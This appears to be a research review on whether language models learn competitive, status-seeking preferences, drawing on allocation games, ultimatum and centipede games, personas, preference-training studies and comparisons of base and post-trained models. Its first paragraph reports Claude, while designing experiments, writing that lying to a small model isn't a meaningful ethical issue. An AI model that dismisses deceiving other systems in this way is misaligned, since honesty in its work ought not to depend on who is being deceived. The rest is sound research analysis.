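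Claude also expresses more concern for larger models, at least when it designs experiments on them. The researchers named 66 open models as possible subjects, ranging from 0.27 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and the rank correlation between size and Claude's expressed concern was 0.86. In one case Claude wrote that "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue". Claude may likewise care less about a small model's points than a large model's, though this experiment didn't involve points.

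In a scripted test where Claude had to abandon its own task to help another agent, it kept working when the agent expressed moderate distress or less and almost always helped when the distress was high. In another test, Claude was reviewing conversations and could step in when one agent abused another, but doing so left other conversations unreviewed. It always stepped in when fewer than three would go unreviewed, and did so less often as the number rose. These results cover only the three conversations, out of six, in which the number left unreviewed made a difference. Stepping in mainly hurt the agents in the other conversations, so the test doesn't show how much of its own payoff Claude would give up.

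The description of Claude's role had the largest effects. Claude shared almost every time when the prompt made it a steward of everyone's computing capacity, and almost never when the prompt made it responsible for one service and told it to get that service's work done. Its preference for its own family was most visible under a minimal description that favored neither answer. As in the adviser prompt used by Cook and colleagues, a role can give the model a goal, and a strong enough goal hides what the model would otherwise do.

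Other research suggests that similarity encourages cooperation. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) paired 23 models in all 276 possible ways, including each with itself, and found more cooperation between models with similar internal representations. Akash Kundu and colleagues, whom Cassel and colleagues cite, found that models cooperated more when told that the other player was very similar to them. A selfish player may cooperate with a copy of itself because it expects the copy to make the same choice, so these results needn't reflect concern for the other player. Allocation choices remove this selfish reason to cooperate, because the other player has no decision to make.

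### Senior experts and junior trainees

A model that had absorbed a human concern for status might respond to rank even when no points are at stake. In a Columbia University master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) adapted a 1972 experiment on military rank. Two models separately rated how positive a film review was, learned each other's status and rating, and could then revise their own ratings. A model "deferred" if it moved its rating towards its partner's. The table shows how often models deferred in about 500 trials of each version.

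| Pair | Labels | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | equal | 42.5 percent | 44.1 percent |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | senior, junior | 24.1 percent | 59.2 percent |
| GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-3.5 Turbo | none | 75.8 percent | 75.4 percent |
| GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-3.5 Turbo | equal | 75.7 percent | 77.9 percent |
| GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-3.5 Turbo | senior, junior | 37.1 percent | 77.6 percent |
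| GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-3.5 Turbo | junior, senior | 77.1 percent | 74.1 percent |

Between identical models, the labels created a gap of 35 percentage points. But besides describing rank, the labels specified whose judgment should take precedence. An earlier pilot that described only credentials and expertise produced a gap of 6 points, which was not statistically significant. Barkett concludes that models respond mainly to explicit instructions about authority and much less to the social cues that influence people.

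Barkett also concludes that differences in ability matter more than status, because GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred so often to the stronger GPT-4.1 nano. The table doesn't support this well, because with equal labels or none, the stronger model deferred about as often as the weaker one. A simpler explanation is that two different models disagree more often than two copies of one model. Neither model could count as deferring if their first ratings were the same, so more frequent agreement would lower the rates for identical pairs. Counting only trials in which the first ratings differed would show how much of the effect remains.

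The thesis discusses the risk of status-seeking, but the models had no way to seek status. The prompt assigned their ranks, which they could not change, and they lost nothing by deferring. To test for a positional preference, the experimenter could let the junior model give up points to become the senior one, with no benefit beyond the rank itself.

### "Opponent", "partner" and the instruction to win

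Few experiments seem to change only the competitive wording of a game. Prompts usually combine several cues. For example, the system prompt in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the other player an opponent and tells the model to maximize its own cumulative payoff. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* uses the word "partner". Comparing their results wouldn't isolate the effect of either word, because the games and the other instructions differ too.

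In a strategic game, such as the auctions Ferraz and Houf ran, a label for the other player may also change what a player expects the other to do. Allocation choices avoid this problem because the model's choice fixes both payoffs, so a tester could use them to compare the labels "the other participant", "your partner" and "your opponent".

Experiments need to vary the stated goal separately. The table shows what an obedient model would pick under different instructions in two of the earlier allocation choices.

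| Instruction | Behind: 5 and 7, or 4 and 2 | Ahead: 6 and 4, or 5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Earn as many points as you can | 5 and 7 | 6 and 4 |
| Finish with more points than the other player | 4 and 2 | 6 and 4 |
| Finish as far ahead as you can | 4 and 2 | 5 and 1 |

A model that follows instructions makes these choices whatever its own γ is. Under the last instruction, a model that otherwise gives no weight to the rival's points would give up a point to widen its lead, and a tester who ignored the instruction would conclude that its γ was above 0.5. That estimate would only measure how well the model followed the prompt. It could still help a company that tells its agent to beat a competitor and wants to know how much money the agent will sacrifice to do so, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned a preference for status from human writing.

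Choices that depart from an instruction are more informative than choices that follow it. If a model is told to earn as many points as possible but prefers 4 points for itself and 2 for the other player to 5 and 7, it has put its relative position ahead of its assigned goal, provided it has interpreted the payoffs correctly. A model told to finish with more points than the other player has no reason to move from 6 and 4 to 5 and 1. If it does, it may prefer a larger lead, or it may have interpreted the instruction as a request to win by as much as possible.

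A prompt can also imply a goal without stating it. Ramamoorthy and colleagues told their models that the study scored them out of 100, and a visible leaderboard would be a stronger hint. Language models learn to work out what a user wants from small clues, so a model may treat a ranking as a request to climb it. One control is to report the same points in an ordinary sentence, with no ranking. Another is to show the prompt to fresh copies of the model and ask what the goal is. If most answer that it is to finish first, the model is probably following an implied instruction when it chooses competitively under that prompt.

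These comparisons need more answers than a single estimate does. With 100 independent answers to each version and rates near 50 percent, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 14 percentage points, and with 400 answers to each it is about 7. The answers should cover several paraphrases, since a difference that appears with only one phrasing may have little to do with the word "opponent".

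## Persona instructions and training

A competitive persona works like an instruction to win, except that it describes the player instead of setting a goal for one game. Choices made under such a persona show that a model can act competitively, but only choices made without the persona or instruction are evidence of whether models have learned a concern for status.

A competitive persona is still useful as a control. Suppose a model picks 6 points for itself and 4 for its rival over 5 for itself and 1 for its rival. If it makes the same choice when instructed to care only about its lead, it may have misread the payoffs, or its training may stop it from harming another player in any game. Its choice without the persona would then be weak evidence of how much it values a lead.

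### Characters, stated values and past choices

| Form of persona | Example | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Character | "a fiercely competitive athlete" | what such a person wants, and which option provides it |
| Stated value | "you want to do better than others" | which option fits the value |
| Past choices | took 85 and 15 over 100 and 50 | what trade-off the choices imply, and which option fits it |

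A persona instruction that states a value leaves the least to interpretation, so it mainly tests whether the model follows instructions and reads payoffs correctly. When the instruction names a character, such as an athlete, the model also draws on what people have written about such characters. If it plays the athlete more harshly than the payoffs justify, it has learned a stereotype of competitive people, which is different from having their preferences.

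A record of past choices is the hardest test of understanding. A player that chose 85 points for itself and 15 for its rival over 100 and 50 has a gap weight γ above 0.75. It should also give up one point to remove three from a rival it is already beating, since that requires only a γ above 0.5. The record doesn't show whether it would give up one point to remove two, which requires a γ above 1.

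### From GPT-3 to GPT-4o

In the first draft of their paper, from 2023, Horton and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3 with three stated values: caring only about fairness between the players, only about the total payoff, or only about one's own payoff. Phelps and Russell (2025) report in *The machine psychology of cooperation* that the newer versions followed these values, while the values made no difference in older versions.

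The 2026 revision repeats the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek, which played six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games 100 times each. The models nearly always followed the value in the prompt. One exception was a game in which the chooser can take 200 points and give the other player 800, or leave both with nothing. A player who cares only about fairness should leave both with nothing, but DeepSeek and Llama-3-70B did not. A competitive player would also leave both with nothing if its γ were above 0.33. None of the three values in the prompts was competitive, but some models might also fail to follow a competitive persona when it calls for destroying points.

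Without a persona, Llama-3-70B tended to choose selfishly, and the other three models tended to choose the larger total. In one game, choosing the larger total means taking 500 points and giving the other player 700, instead of taking 600 and giving the other player 300. Only a player with γ below −0.2 would make that choice.

Horton and colleagues also mixed the three personas in the proportions that best matched the human choices. For three of the four models, the best mixture was roughly half selfish and half total-maximising, with no fairness persona. In a new set of two-stage games, the mixtures had roughly half the average squared error of the models with no persona. A competitive persona would probably not have improved the original fit much, since every human subject took the 200 points in the game described above. Horton and colleagues also cite an experiment in which giving models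 hobbies or favourite television shows did little to improve predictions. Similarly, demographic profiles barely changed most models' dictator offers in the Federal Reserve study.

### Five roles for GPT-3.5

Phelps and Russell tested a competitive persona as one of five roles they gave to three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Four of the roles were each written as three different characters, and the fifth, a control, was written as three neutral prompts. The models played a dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round of the dilemma, both players earn 5 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 7 and the other earns nothing.

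| Role | Example | Gave away as dictator | Cooperated in the dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | selfless philanthropist | 44 percent | 67 percent |
| Cooperative | diplomatic negotiator | 38 percent | 62 percent |
| Control | helpful assistant | 18 percent | 56 percent |
| Selfish | shrewd businessperson | 5 percent | 41 percent |
| Competitive | fiercely competitive athlete | 3 percent | 34 percent |

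The selfish and competitive roles didn't differ significantly in the dictator game, where greed and rivalry lead to the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the competitive roles cooperated less than the selfish ones. The payoffs don't support attributing this difference to a gap weight, although it looks like the effect of one.

The model faced four kinds of partner. Two always made the same move. Against them, defecting every round gives a player both the most points and the largest lead. The other two played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move after a fixed first move. Against tit-for-tat, a player gains 7 points on its partner by defecting while the partner cooperates, but loses that gain when it returns to cooperating. Its final lead therefore depends only on its last move. If the partner starts by cooperating, a player who cooperates for five rounds and then defects finishes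 with 32 points to the partner's 25. A player who always defects finishes with 22 to 15, also a 7-point lead.

A selfish player and a competitive one would therefore play identically against all four partners if they knew each partner's strategy. Always defecting against tit-for-tat lowers both players' scores by 10 points, which makes sense only for a player with a spite weight above 1. The models didn't know the strategies, and a player who expects its partner to defect may defect from the start. Still, the simplest explanation for the difference is that GPT-3.5 associated competitive characters with less cooperation than selfish ones. The roles also overlapped, since one of the competitive characters was a trader who "prioritizes personal gain", and the dictator game instructions gave every character the goal of earning money for itself.

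When given no role or a neutral one, the models cooperated almost as often as when they played cooperative characters. Phelps and Russell argue that a model has no character of its own and only plays the characters that prompts elicit, including the helpful assistant. If they are right, an "unprompted" choice is the assistant's choice, which is still the one to measure because most users interact with the assistant.

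In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a more precisely defined competitive persona, with a social value orientation between −12.04° and −45° (a γ of about 0.27 or more). Eight agents harvested a shared stock that regrew after each round and could run out. When GPT-4o played a group's permanent leader, it took about 35 units per round with the competitive persona, 9 with an individualistic one and 5 with a prosocial one. The competitive leader usually exhausted the stock in the first round but still earned about 38 units in total, compared with about 28 for the prosocial leader. Taking more gave it both a higher payoff and a bigger lead, so the experiment doesn't show whether the persona would make GPT-4o accept a lower payoff to stay ahead.

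### Fifty-six sets of human choices

In October 2026, Saponara and colleagues tested whether eight models could act on a record of someone's past choices. The records and the human comparison data came from *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), in which 326 people answered the six slider items and then played a centipede game.

In this game, two players take turns either passing or ending the game by taking three quarters of the pot and leaving the rest to the other player. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. If nobody has ended the game after six turns, both players get nothing in one version (the zero-end game) and 140 points each in the other (the fair-end game).

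Competitive players should take the pot earlier than selfish ones. On the first turn, a player can take 30 points and leave the other 10. If it passes and the other player takes the pot, it gets 20 and the other gets 60. If both pass, it can take 90 and leave 30. A player who cares only about its own points should pass if it sees more than a 14 percent chance that the other will pass too. A player with a γ of 1 needs a chance above 41 percent. But a selfish player who thinks the other is unlikely to pass would also take the pot at once, so taking early isn't enough to identify a competitive player.

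The researchers first had the models play without seeing anyone's slider choices. They then gave each model 56 different sets of choices from the human sample, one at a time, and weighted the results by how many people had made each set of choices. In the prompt, they listed the six choices, stated the resulting angle and its category, and told the model to act accordingly. In another version, they asked the model to predict what the person who made those choices would do.

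| | Zero-end game | Fair-end game |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from human play, no record | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Average distance with the records | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Average reduction for each model | 25 percent | 36 percent |
| Models closer to human play than coin-flipping, with the records | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Distance here is the average difference between a model's chance of taking the pot on each turn and the human rate. Some of the improvement may come from averaging over 56 prompts, because the models' default play was far more predictable than people's. In the zero-end game, a player that flips a coin on every turn also came closer to human play than six of the eight models did.

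However, the models generally took the pot less often when the record was more prosocial. The table shows how often a model would take the pot in the fair-end game, calculated from the curves that Saponara and colleagues fitted across all eight models.

| Turn | Prosocial record (37°) | Individualistic record (8°) | Gap-maximiser's record (−16°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 percent | 26 percent | 43 percent |
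| 3 | 35 percent | 70 percent | 89 percent |
| 6 | 33 percent | 54 percent | 70 percent |

The records shift the models' choices in the right direction, but not by the right amounts. On the last turn, the player can take 180 points and leave the other player 60, or give both players 140. An individualistic player and a competitive one should both take the 180 every time. Models with an individualistic record did so only about half the time, so they seem to have treated the record as a hint to be more or less generous, without working out what a player with that record would prefer.

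GPT-5.4 Mini produced one of the two closest matches to human play, although it usually failed the comprehension test on the game's payoffs. A model can apparently get close to human averages by associating "prosocial" with passing. Every prompt included the category, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models could have inferred it from the six choices. Removing the category, or labeling a competitive record "prosocial", could test this.

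The last column of the table may be based on very few competitive records or none. Saponara and colleagues don't report how many of the 56 were competitive. In the large international sample described earlier, 2.7 percent of people came out as competitors on the slider, and at that rate a sample of 326 would include about nine. Because the researchers weighted each record by how common it was, nine people would barely affect the 25 and 36 percent. The three most common angles were 8°, 35° and 37°, so the experiment mainly tests whether models can tell prosocial people from individualistic ones. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could count the competitive records and analyse them separately.

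The models also completed the slider without any record. Reversing the order of the options lowered the angle on average, though it raised GPT-5.4's. Asking the models to predict a participant's choice instead of giving their own raised the average angle and moved GPT-5.4 from self-interested to prosocial. Every model's average stayed between about 8° and 37°, well above the competitive range.

A model's average slider angle didn't predict when it would stop the centipede game. Eight models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but the models' default play was fairly stable across prompts and versions of the game. For example, GPT-5.1 passed on every turn of the fair-end game, while Gemma 4 31B took the pot at almost every opportunity.

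Saponara and colleagues conclude that a model can match its behaviour to a description of someone's preferences without having stable preferences itself. Their results support this if "match" means only that the behaviour shifts in the direction the description implies.

### Training a model on a utility function

Training can change a model's choices without any persona in the prompt. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained models to follow one of two utility functions. The first, *homo economicus*, values only its own payoff. The second, *homo moralis*, also asks what would happen if everyone acted as it does:

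U = (1 − κ)·(own payoff, given the other's choice) + κ·(own payoff if the other chose the same)

In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating with a partner who cooperates is worth 5, and defecting is worth 7 − 4κ, so a *homo moralis* cooperates if κ is above 0.5. Neither function gives any weight to the other player's payoff, so neither describes a competitive player.

*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* (Chen, Hansen and Lu) reports how GPT-4o played prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games with varying payoffs before the extra training. Its guilt parameter β was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people, and its envy parameter α was 0.18, compared with 0.16. A competitive player has a negative β, so the estimate suggests that GPT-4o was not competitive. But its choices barely responded to changes in the payoffs, so the estimate may reflect a habit of cooperating more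 than a weighing of payoffs. Its α doesn't generalize well either. A responder with an α of 0.18 rejects offers below about 13 percent, whereas Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o would accept $1 out of $100.

Purely self-interested and Kantian personas shifted GPT-4o's average behaviour only modestly and didn't make it respond to payoffs. GPT-4o had followed personas much more closely in Horton and colleagues' dictator games, probably because those games required a single choice between two visible allocations. In the strategic games, the model also had to predict the other player and connect that prediction to its own move.

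The researchers then trained GPT-4o on a few hundred artificial examples for each utility function. Each example paired a set of payoffs with the best action under that function and a written explanation. After training, the models' estimated preferences had moved towards the intended function, and the models' actions now fitted their predictions about the other player.

The training also changed the models' behavior outside the games in the training examples. In a simulated market with two sellers, the *homo economicus* model settled at the monopoly price, while the *homo moralis* model resisted stable price-fixing. The *homo moralis* training also raised a score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety rules) from 0.22 to 0.84. A model trained to get ahead of other players in games might therefore behave differently in other settings.

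Nobody appears to have trained a model on the gap function in this way, but doing so would help check whether the usual tests can detect a competitive preference. A model trained on allocation choices that fit a γ of 1 should spend 37.5 against a similar player in a contest for 100 points, even if it has never seen that game before, while a selfish player would spend 25. If the tests can't detect a preference deliberately trained into a model, their failure to find one in ordinary models is only weak evidence that it isn't there.

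### Comparing base and post-trained models

Deliberately training a preference into a model shows that models can acquire one, but doesn't show where an ordinary model's preferences came from. Developers first train a base model to predict text, most of it written by people. They then post-train it, using example answers and human or automated ratings, to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. The claim that models absorb a concern for status from human writing is mainly about the first stage, but nearly all the results so far come from models that have gone through both. Giving the same choices to a base model and its post-trained version would help separate the effects of the two stages.

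| Base model | Post-trained model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for a lead | Pays for a lead | The preference came from the text and survived post-training |
| Pays for a lead | Doesn't pay | Post-training removed or suppressed the preference |
| Doesn't pay | Pays for a lead | Post-training produced the preference |
| Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Neither stage produced a preference that the test can detect |

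The comparison would also test Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that safety training might explain why models were worse at following competitive values than prosocial ones. If it does, a base model should continue a competitive player's record more accurately than its post-trained version.

A base model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions, so the tester could give it a record of an experiment that ends just before a participant's choice, then measure the probability it assigns to each option. The post-trained model should be tested on the same text as well as the usual chat version. Otherwise, the effect of a different format could be mistaken for an effect of training.

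If a base model gives the competitive option a 10 percent chance, it may be predicting that one participant in ten is competitive, which is different from having a weak competitive preference of its own. The tester should therefore also compare the base model's probabilities with how often people choose each option.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared a base model with its post-trained version on choices where a better rank costs points. The closest evidence comes from models that were all post-trained. Phelps and Russell's three versions of GPT-3.5 differed mainly in how much training from human feedback they had received, and the newest played the altruistic and selfish roles more consistently. When not given a competitive or selfish role, all three resembled the cooperative characters. Saponara and colleagues found a larger change between GPT-5.1, which always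 passed in the fair-end game, and GPT-5.4, which always took the pot from the third turn. They suggest that OpenAI may have been correcting a tendency to please users, but the two models may differ in many other ways.

Open-weight models allow a cleaner comparison. OLMo 2's developers released the base model, the final version and several stages in between. A tester could offer each one a choice between two outcomes, 6 for itself and 4 for the other player or 5 for itself and 1 for the other player, and see at which stage, if any, the answer changes.

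## From a game score to a claim about status motivation

If a model gives up a point to finish ahead because it has a lasting preference for a bigger lead, the same preference should affect its choices in other games. With a gap weight γ of 0.5, for example, it should reject ultimatum offers below 25 percent. It should also spend about 33 points on a shared prize of 100 when the other player has spent 25, whereas a player who wants only points would spend 25. If the model does neither, its original choice is evidence of how it responds to one prompt, but not yet of a motive.

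Generosity seems to pass this kind of test. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) derived a steering vector (another name for a control vector) from the dictator game and applied it in other games. Steering one way raised dictator gifts, public-goods contributions and trust-game investments, and steering the other way lowered them. Ultimatum offers and responses also moved towards or away from fairness. The paper also applied the vector to three trick questions with numerical answers, a sensible precaution because a vector that raised every number would look like generosity. A vector for wanting a lead would have to pass the same test.

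### Inferring preferences from play

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) tested more broadly whether preferences carry over between tasks. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B each played three games against a scripted partner. Each game lasted one to five rounds. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

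- In the public-goods game, contributing a token cost the contributor money but raised the pair's total.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players risked losing part of what they had kept if their joint contributions fell below a threshold.
- In the common-pool dilemma, players put effort into harvesting a shared stock, and each unit of effort earned less as total effort rose.

The prompt stated the partner's rule, so the models didn't have to guess how the partner would respond. Each game had 500 scenarios, and in some of them one player started up to 30 tokens ahead. The players' choices also had an environmental effect, which the prompt reported but which never counted toward anyone's earnings.

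Leaving out a constant that sets the scale, the utility function is

U = m·[(1 − a)·own + a·other] − e·|own − other| + v·environment

The weights m, |e| and v add up to 1. The material weight m applies to money, and altruism a is the share of m placed on the partner's payoff, from 0 to 1. The inequality weight e runs from −1 to 1 and is positive for a player who dislikes a payoff gap and negative for one who seeks it.

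A choice also depends on how well the model plans, so a low contribution could come from indifference to the partner or from a failure to think about later rounds. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated five other parameters alongside the preferences: how reliably the model picks the action it values most, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it picks at random. When they assumed perfect planning instead, the fitted preferences predicted new scenarios less well. They acknowledge that estimating everything together doesn't guarantee that preferences and errors can be uniquely separated.

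They also estimated the preferences from 15 elicitation instruments, which are sets of direct choices with no later rounds. These included the social value orientation slider, dictator choices and donations to environmental causes. The table compares the two sets of estimates for models without a persona.

| Preference | From direct choices | From the three games |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism (a) | about 0.5 | close to 0 |
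| Inequality weight (e) | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Environmental weight (v) | high | much lower |

In their direct choices, the models valued the partner's money about as much as their own, but in the games they pursued their own money. Planning for later rounds can't explain the whole difference, because all three models still earned more for themselves in the final round than their direct choices predicted.

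Abels and colleagues then gave the models 24 persona profiles with different priorities. They fitted the parameters in one game and used the same values to predict choices in another. These parameters usually predicted the model's actual move at least as accurately as a perfect planner that knew the persona's intended priorities, and those from the collective-risk dilemma transferred best. This is good evidence that an instructed priority carries over from game to game, but weaker evidence that a model without instructions has stable priorities, because the transfer test used only models with personas.

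The inequality weight followed the instructions closely at the extremes and less closely in between.

| Intended inequality weight | Average from games | Average from direct choices |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (seeks the largest gap) | −0.988 | −0.967 |
| −0.5 | −0.270 | −0.338 |
| 1 (seeks the smallest gap) | 0.982 | 0.999 |

The shortfall in the middle row could matter a great deal. For a player who is ahead and has no altruism, −e/m is equivalent to γ. If the player puts half the weight on its own payoff and half on a larger gap, its γ is 1, and it will give up one point to remove more than two of the other player's. If e were −0.27 and the rest of the weight were on its own payoff, γ would be about 0.37, and it would give up one point only to remove more than 3.7.

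### Why a weight near zero doesn't rule out competitiveness

The function includes the size of the payoff gap but not its direction, so a player that seeks inequality isn't necessarily competitive. With m at 0.5, e at −0.5 and no altruism, a player would choose 3 points for itself and 9 for the other player over 4 and 6, while a competitive player would choose 4 and 6. If the options are 5 and 7 or 4 and 2, the gap is two points either way, so no combination of weights favors 4 and 2, even though it puts the player ahead.

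A competitive model in these games would probably receive an inequality weight near zero. It would act to shrink the gap when behind and widen it when ahead, and because the possible starting gaps are symmetrical, these tendencies would roughly cancel out. Its altruism estimate would fall to zero, the lowest value the function allows. Abels and colleagues found these same values in the games, so their estimates fit a competitive model just as well as one that maximizes only its own payoff.

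Letting altruism fall below zero would fix this, because the material part of the function would then be the gap function with γ = −a. The common-pool dilemma would be the best game for detecting a positive γ. In one version, the partner puts in 5 units of effort. If the model puts in 7, it earns 18.4 tokens and the partner earns 16. If the model puts in 8, it earns 18 and the partner earns 15, so the model's utility rises only if its γ is above 0.67. The public-goods game can't reveal a positive γ, because keeping everything gives the model both the most money and the largest lead.

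The direct choices are more informative. An altruism of 0.5 corresponds to a γ of −0.5, which is far from competitive, so the three models showed no sign of a positional preference when they chose between allocations directly.

### Five explanations for giving up points to get ahead

Ramamoorthy and colleagues found models choosing 4 and 2 over 5 and 7, and one possible explanation is a concern for status learned from human writing. People write constantly about rank, and a model has to learn what rank means to them to predict what they will say and do. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) provide evidence that descriptions of people can change how a model plays. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on matched sets of artificial documents that differed mainly in the motives of the people described. Copies that read about exploitative users of AI sent less money to strangers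 in a trust game than copies that read about helpful ones, even though the documents described only users of AI. If a modest amount of extra training can change how a model plays, the far larger amount of writing about rivalry in ordinary text might too.

A model may instead be playing the role of a competitor. One paragraph of persona instructions was enough to produce inequality weights near −1. The prompts in the point game named a rival and included whether the model was winning, which could also suggest such a role. If so, the model could behave consistently and give envious reasons, because a good performance of an envious character would include both.

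A third possibility is that the model gives up points out of obedience, because it has concluded that its task is to win. A person given a prompt with a rival and a score out of 100 might well assume the same.

Recall of the experimental literature could have the same effect. Many published experiments describe people who turn down money to avoid being behind, so a model can reproduce that result when given a familiar experiment. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested for this by changing the payoffs of familiar games. Twelve open-weight models received ultimatum offers of 10 to 50 points out of 100, first under the usual rules and then with 40 points guaranteed for rejecting. Under the second rule, a responder maximizing its points would reject any offer below 40. Only R1-Distill, the one model trained to reason,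 did so. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is closer to people's well-known reluctance to accept less than a third of the total than to what the new payoffs favor.

Finally, the model may have miscalculated. Several clear arithmetic errors appeared in the point game, and other studies have found worse mistakes. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), the payoffs were penalties that players should minimize. When the prompt was in Vietnamese and the penalties were a tenth of their usual size, Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently misread the unit and maximized them. A tester who saw only the choices could have mistaken this for self-sacrifice or spite.

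### Four tests that separate them

The five explanations predict different results when a tester changes the setup. The tester can disguise the game as an everyday transaction while still stating both payoffs, increase the number of points the model must give up for each point of lead, replace the rival with a random device, or use a base model without post-training. In the table, the device holds the other points and nobody receives them. If the device only makes decisions for a real participant, the test is different, because the model can still finish ahead of someone.

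| Why the model gives up points | Disguised wording | A lead costs more | A device holds the other points | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It learned a concern for status | still pays | stops at a consistent price | stops | also pays |
| It is playing a competitor | pays if the new story has a competitor | pays at almost any price | pays if the story makes the device an opponent | pays if the text presents a competitor |
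| It thinks the task is to win | stops if nothing suggests a contest | keeps paying for first place, but not for a wider lead | pays if the device has a score | pays less often |
| It recalls an experiment | stops if it no longer recognizes the game | keeps giving the same answer | depends on what it has read about devices | also pays |
| It miscalculates | changes unpredictably | shows no consistent pattern | makes similar errors | probably makes more errors |

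Some predictions overlap, so no single test is enough. For example, a model that passes the first two tests could still be playing a consistent character.

Nobody appears to have repeated the choice between 5 and 7 or 4 and 2 in a disguised form. In the Federal Reserve study, disguising a dictator game often changed how much models gave, but the game's payoffs couldn't separate greed from rivalry. Bin Tareaf found that merely reversing the order in which the prompt listed two actions lowered cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 40 for Llama-3.1, which no preference between payoffs can explain. But changes to the prompt's form had a statistically significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to its content, such as a new persona or a moral description of the actions.

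Claude-3.7-Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 reportedly gave up one point to move from second place to first, then refused to give up more for a wider lead. This favors the view that some models interpreted the game as a contest they were supposed to win, but a model that gave moderate weight to the gap in scores, or had a dislike of being behind, would make the same choices. The choices count against the idea that these two models were playing the role of a ruthless competitor.

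R1-Distill's ultimatum responses rule out any substantial gap weight (γ) in that game. If the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, accepting 45 points leaves the responder 10 points behind, while rejecting gives it the guaranteed 40 points and a 40-point lead. It accepts only if 45 − 10γ is at least 40 + 40γ, which requires a γ of 0.1 or less. A responder with a γ above 0.25 would refuse even an equal split. R1-Distill accepted 40, 45 and 50, so its γ was close to zero. Most of the other models didn't respond to the guaranteed 40 points as a player who wanted money would, so it makes little sense to estimate γ from their answers. Qwen3-8B, for example, accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejecting would have given it 40.

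Payoff size can also change how a persona affects a model's play. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* found that when no payoff was larger than 1, all five models it tested cooperated more under a selfish persona than under a cooperative one. At larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative persona. A tester who increases how much payoff a model must give up to get ahead of the other player should therefore do so at several payoff scales.

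The closest evidence on random devices comes from Kumar and colleagues' trust game. The model started with $10 and could send some of it to a partner. The amount sent tripled, and then either the partner or a random device decided how much to return. In both cases, the partner kept the rest. The table shows the average amount the model sent after ten exchanges in which the partner or device had returned very little.

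| Documents used in training | Sent when a person decides the return | Sent when a device decides |
|---|---|---|
| People who exploit others | $0.08 | $7.19 |
| People who help others | $4.30 | $5.40 |

A model that cared about the payoff gap would have sent little whether a person or a device decided how much to return. If it sent $7.19 and the device returned nothing, the model would keep $2.81 and the other participant would have $21.57. The copies trained on exploitation seem to have learned to distrust people or to refuse to let people exploit them, and neither is a wish to finish ahead. The contrast was weaker in a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, which sent $1.50 when a person decided and $3.50 when a device did. The experiment therefore supports the claim that text about people can change how a model treats them, but not the claim that models learn to want to finish ahead.

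*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata et al., 2026) compared how well base models and their post-trained versions predicted the choices of 208,021 participants in hundreds of behavioral experiments. The base models nearly always did better. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 between the Qwen2 and Qwen3.5 generations. A human concern for status should therefore be easier to find in a base model. But a model can accurately predict that some people will give up money to finish ahead without preferring to finish ahead itself, and the study didn't isolate choices where a better rank cost money.

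### Why a model might refuse

A model that chooses a payoff of 5 for itself and 7 for the other player over 4 and 2 may have no preference about the payoff gap. It may also have one but give more weight to fairness it acquired in post-training. Human raters tend to approve of cooperative and considerate answers, so training a model on their ratings could produce an assistant that avoids hurting another player in almost any game. In that case, the choice would reflect post-training and wouldn't show whether the base model learned a concern for status.

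The other explanations apply here too. The model may have treated earning points as its task, repeated the standard answer to a famous game, or misread the payoffs.

If a model already refuses to give up points for a lead over the other player, the tester learns nothing by asking it to give up more, and should instead offer a lead that requires giving up none. A choice between 85 points each and 85 for the model with 15 for the other player does this, because the model gets 85 either way.

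| Why the model refuses | Disguised wording | A lead is free | A lead is free and a device holds the other points | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has no interest in the gap | still refuses | has no preference | has no preference | probably also refuses |
| Post-training made it fair | still refuses if it notices the other person's loss | still refuses | has no preference | takes the lead more often |
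| It thinks the task is to earn points | may change with the apparent task | has no preference | has no preference | refuses less consistently |
| It recalls a standard answer | may change | gives the standard answer | may still give the standard answer | also refuses |
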